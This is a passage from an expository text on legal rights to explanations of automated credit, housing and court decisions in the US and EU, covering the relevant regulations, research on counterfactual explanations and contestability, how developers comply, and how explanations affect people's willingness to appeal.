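In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. A lender can't just say that someone failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The commentary also allows lenders to write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

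The commentary accepts choosing the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. With the phone company's formula, this is the same calculation that gives the SHAP scores. A lender can therefore turn a SHAP ranking into a lawful notice, but the notice won't show what would have changed the decision. The commentary also accepts comparing the applicant with those who only just passed, which can put the reasons in a different order.

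These duties still apply, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn some of its guidance. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, it told lenders that having a model too complex to explain was no excuse. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the CFPB withdrew those circulars on 12 May 2025, but the duty in the statute remained. The CFPB then amended Regulation B with a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). A summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices.

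One of the three does affect what people can do with a notice. The rule removes liability for practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. If a notice shows that a lender uses a factor that mostly hurts women, a refused applicant now has fewer grounds for complaint under this regulation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. It covers decisions that rely on the output of a listed high-risk AI system and seriously affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, whereas the GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions. However, the CJEU interprets "decision" in the GDPR broadly. In the 2023 SCHUFA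 case, it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that Article 86 therefore doesn't cover credit scoring, because the new Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation. A monthly phone subscription usually isn't a credit agreement, so a case like CK's would probably still depend on the GDPR.

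| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the person can get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated, with serious effects | Which data the firm used and how | Applies since 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation, human intervention and a review | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a listed high-risk AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 in the Act as adopted |
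| Regulation B | Refusals of credit in the United States | Specific principal reasons | In force |

Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems, including the article that defines them, to as late as December 2027. A postponement would make it doubtful whether anyone could use the right in Article 86 in the meantime. In the United States, a Colorado law that requires explanations of consequential decisions starts on 1 January 2027.

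### Changing the next decision or overturning the last one

A refused applicant may want to do better next time or to have the refusal withdrawn. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call the first aim *recourse* and the second *contestability*, and point out that they require different information. For recourse, people need to know about things they can change, such as late bills. To contest a decision, they often need to know about things that should not have counted, such as race or sex, most of which they can't change. A single counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes.

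Counterfactuals can be strong evidence of discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that the model would have offered an interview to a white applicant with the same details, the applicant has enough evidence to demand a review. But the right counterfactual may be hard to find. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject the applicant if only race or only sex were changed, but not if both were. Five yes-or-no characteristics give 31 combinations to check, and a company that doesn't want complaints can choose which ones to disclose.

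Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more pessimistic about explanations as evidence. They set discrimination aside and ask what would prove that a decision was wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. If the phone company accepts someone almost identical to a refused applicant, and both should get the same answer, then one decision is wrong, but it may be the acceptance rather than the refusal. The paper proves similar limits for LIME and for the if-then rules of Anchors. If such an explanation conflicts with people's intuitions about what the model should do, and those intuitions are correct, this shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near their case.

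Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision. The simplest is evidence that the data were wrong. If both late bills belonged to the previous tenant, the corrected score is 590, and a company that trusts its model has to accept the applicant. Another is relevant information the model lacked, such as proof that the applicant had paid rent on time for ten years.

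The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a company could have chosen any of ten equally accurate models, of which seven refuse this applicant and three accept. Either the seven or the three are wrong, so at least 30% of the models are wrong about this person. That is a good reason to look at the case again, but it doesn't mean the refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, because the three models that accept may be the ones that are wrong.

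The two papers disagree less than it seems, because Huang and Grote only ask for enough evidence to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues want enough to reverse the decision. Both also recommend letting people ask the model a limited number of what-if questions. CK could then have tested her own suspicions without depending on the one counterfactual the firm chose to send.

The limit on questions protects the phone company, because anyone who learned its scores for four well-chosen applicants could work out the whole formula. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this risk to trade secrets, and the burden of training several models and reading everyone's additional evidence. They argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to such evidence, but this goes further than the ruling in CK's case, which doesn't require rival models or what-if access.

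### A true reason and a second refusal

An explanation can also fail people who accept the decision and want to qualify next time. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for American public housing, food assistance and student aid. In one example, a family applying for public housing had more than $100,000 in assets and a home they could live in, either of which disqualifies an applicant. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family spent some of the money and reapplied, the authority would refuse them again because of the home.

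The explanation was true and cited the right regulation, so it would pass an accuracy check. Some refusals had several reasons. For 37% of the explanations that stated at least one of those reasons completely, a person who changed everything cited would still be refused. The strongest models cited enough that the person could succeed in 92 to 99% of such cases. Weaker models also did better when asked for every rule that caused the refusal.

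These results were computed, and no applicant read the texts, but they show a weakness in any duty to give only the main reasons. An American notice could accurately name one or two principal reasons and still lead an applicant to fix the wrong thing. A complete list wouldn't always help either. In 86% of the possible public-housing refusals with several reasons, nothing the applicant could reasonably change would be enough, and an honest explanation would have to include that fact.

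### Is the right to an explanation a fiction?

Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can formally comply while the customer learns nothing useful. He wants banks to give a justification instead, which would include the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them. He argues that a bank shouldn't answer a customer with a model's weights, just as nobody expects a judge to explain a ruling by describing which neurons fired.

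The comparison with a judge is helpful but limited. A judge's written reasons matter because a higher court can reject them and later judges may have to follow them, whereas a bank's model will decide the next application by its weights, whatever reasons the bank gave the last customer. If the bank writes a justification without consulting those weights, it may give a sensible but invented reason, like those that language models add to SHAP scores. The ruling in CK's case guards against this by requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". A good letter would need Górski's plain argument and a check that the model worked that way.

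*An Uninterpretable Right* goes further and calls explanation rights a "reassuring but ultimately misleading" response. It argues that legal explanations presuppose understandable causes and reasons that can justify a decision, which most machine-learning systems can't provide. The European consumer organisation BEUC disagrees in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), where it considers the right essential for accountability and redress because, without it, only the companies know how they score people.

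CK's case supports BEUC at least in part. To challenge a refusal that conflicted with a good credit score, she first needed to know which data the agency had used, and a firm can disclose this however complex its model is. The criticism is stronger where people want to know why the model's pattern is a good reason to refuse them, because neither the data nor a counterfactual explains that.

### What developers do with a duty to explain

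Even a well-written duty to explain depends on the people who carry it out. The retina experiments by Nahar and colleagues, which first appeared in 2025 as *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*, tested whether the wording of a policy matters. In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy. Some versions contained a single sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and others added a detailed list of requirements. Some said the purpose was to preserve people's dignity, some said it was to help people work with the AI, and the rest gave no purpose.

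Neither the length nor the purpose made much difference. Students mostly wrote about what seemed natural to them, such as the model's accuracy, and often claimed to have met requirements they had plainly missed. One argued that engineers should spend their time on working systems instead of documentation.

In the second experiment, 70 students got the detailed policy and knew that it would count towards their grade. They met more of its requirements, but only 20% properly reported which personal data the device had used, which is the first thing CK was entitled to know. The device used an eye photograph, age and gender, so one sentence would have been enough. Fewer than half explained how to report misuse or harm. The policy also required language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read, but only four explanations of individual results met that standard on an automatic test.

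More students in the graded group did describe how the device would be used and where it might fail, but that group was a later class with slightly different instructions, so grading may not be the only cause. The results still suggest that a legislator can't expect much from changing "clear" to "clear and meaningful". A requirement that someone can check, such as naming the data used, at least makes it obvious when a company hasn't complied.

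### Explanations that discourage appeals

People who understand a decision may also be less inclined to challenge it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, distributed by ResponseSource in November 2026, gives the average ratings on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell:

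| Explanation | Intention to appeal (1–7) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

The researchers see this as a benefit. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a court does owe people an explanation of how it decided. If the ruling is sound, the losing party also avoids paying for a hopeless appeal.

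Discouraging appeals is dangerous because courts rely on them to correct mistakes. A general description of how the AI works contains no information about whether a particular ruling was right, yet it lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation did. Suppose a court makes 1,000 such rulings, 100 of them wrong, and explanations reduce the share of losers who appeal from 50% to 40%, whether or not the ruling was right. The court then gets 90 fewer appeals against sound rulings, but also 10 fewer against wrong ones, which therefore stand. Similarly, a loan display that hid a model's bias raised trust.

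The participants only imagined a ruling, and people who have really lost a case might react differently. The reported results also don't separate sound rulings from faulty ones. A study that separated them could show whether an explanation serves the purpose that the CJEU gave it in CK's case. Such an explanation should make people less likely to appeal a sound ruling and more likely to appeal a faulty one.
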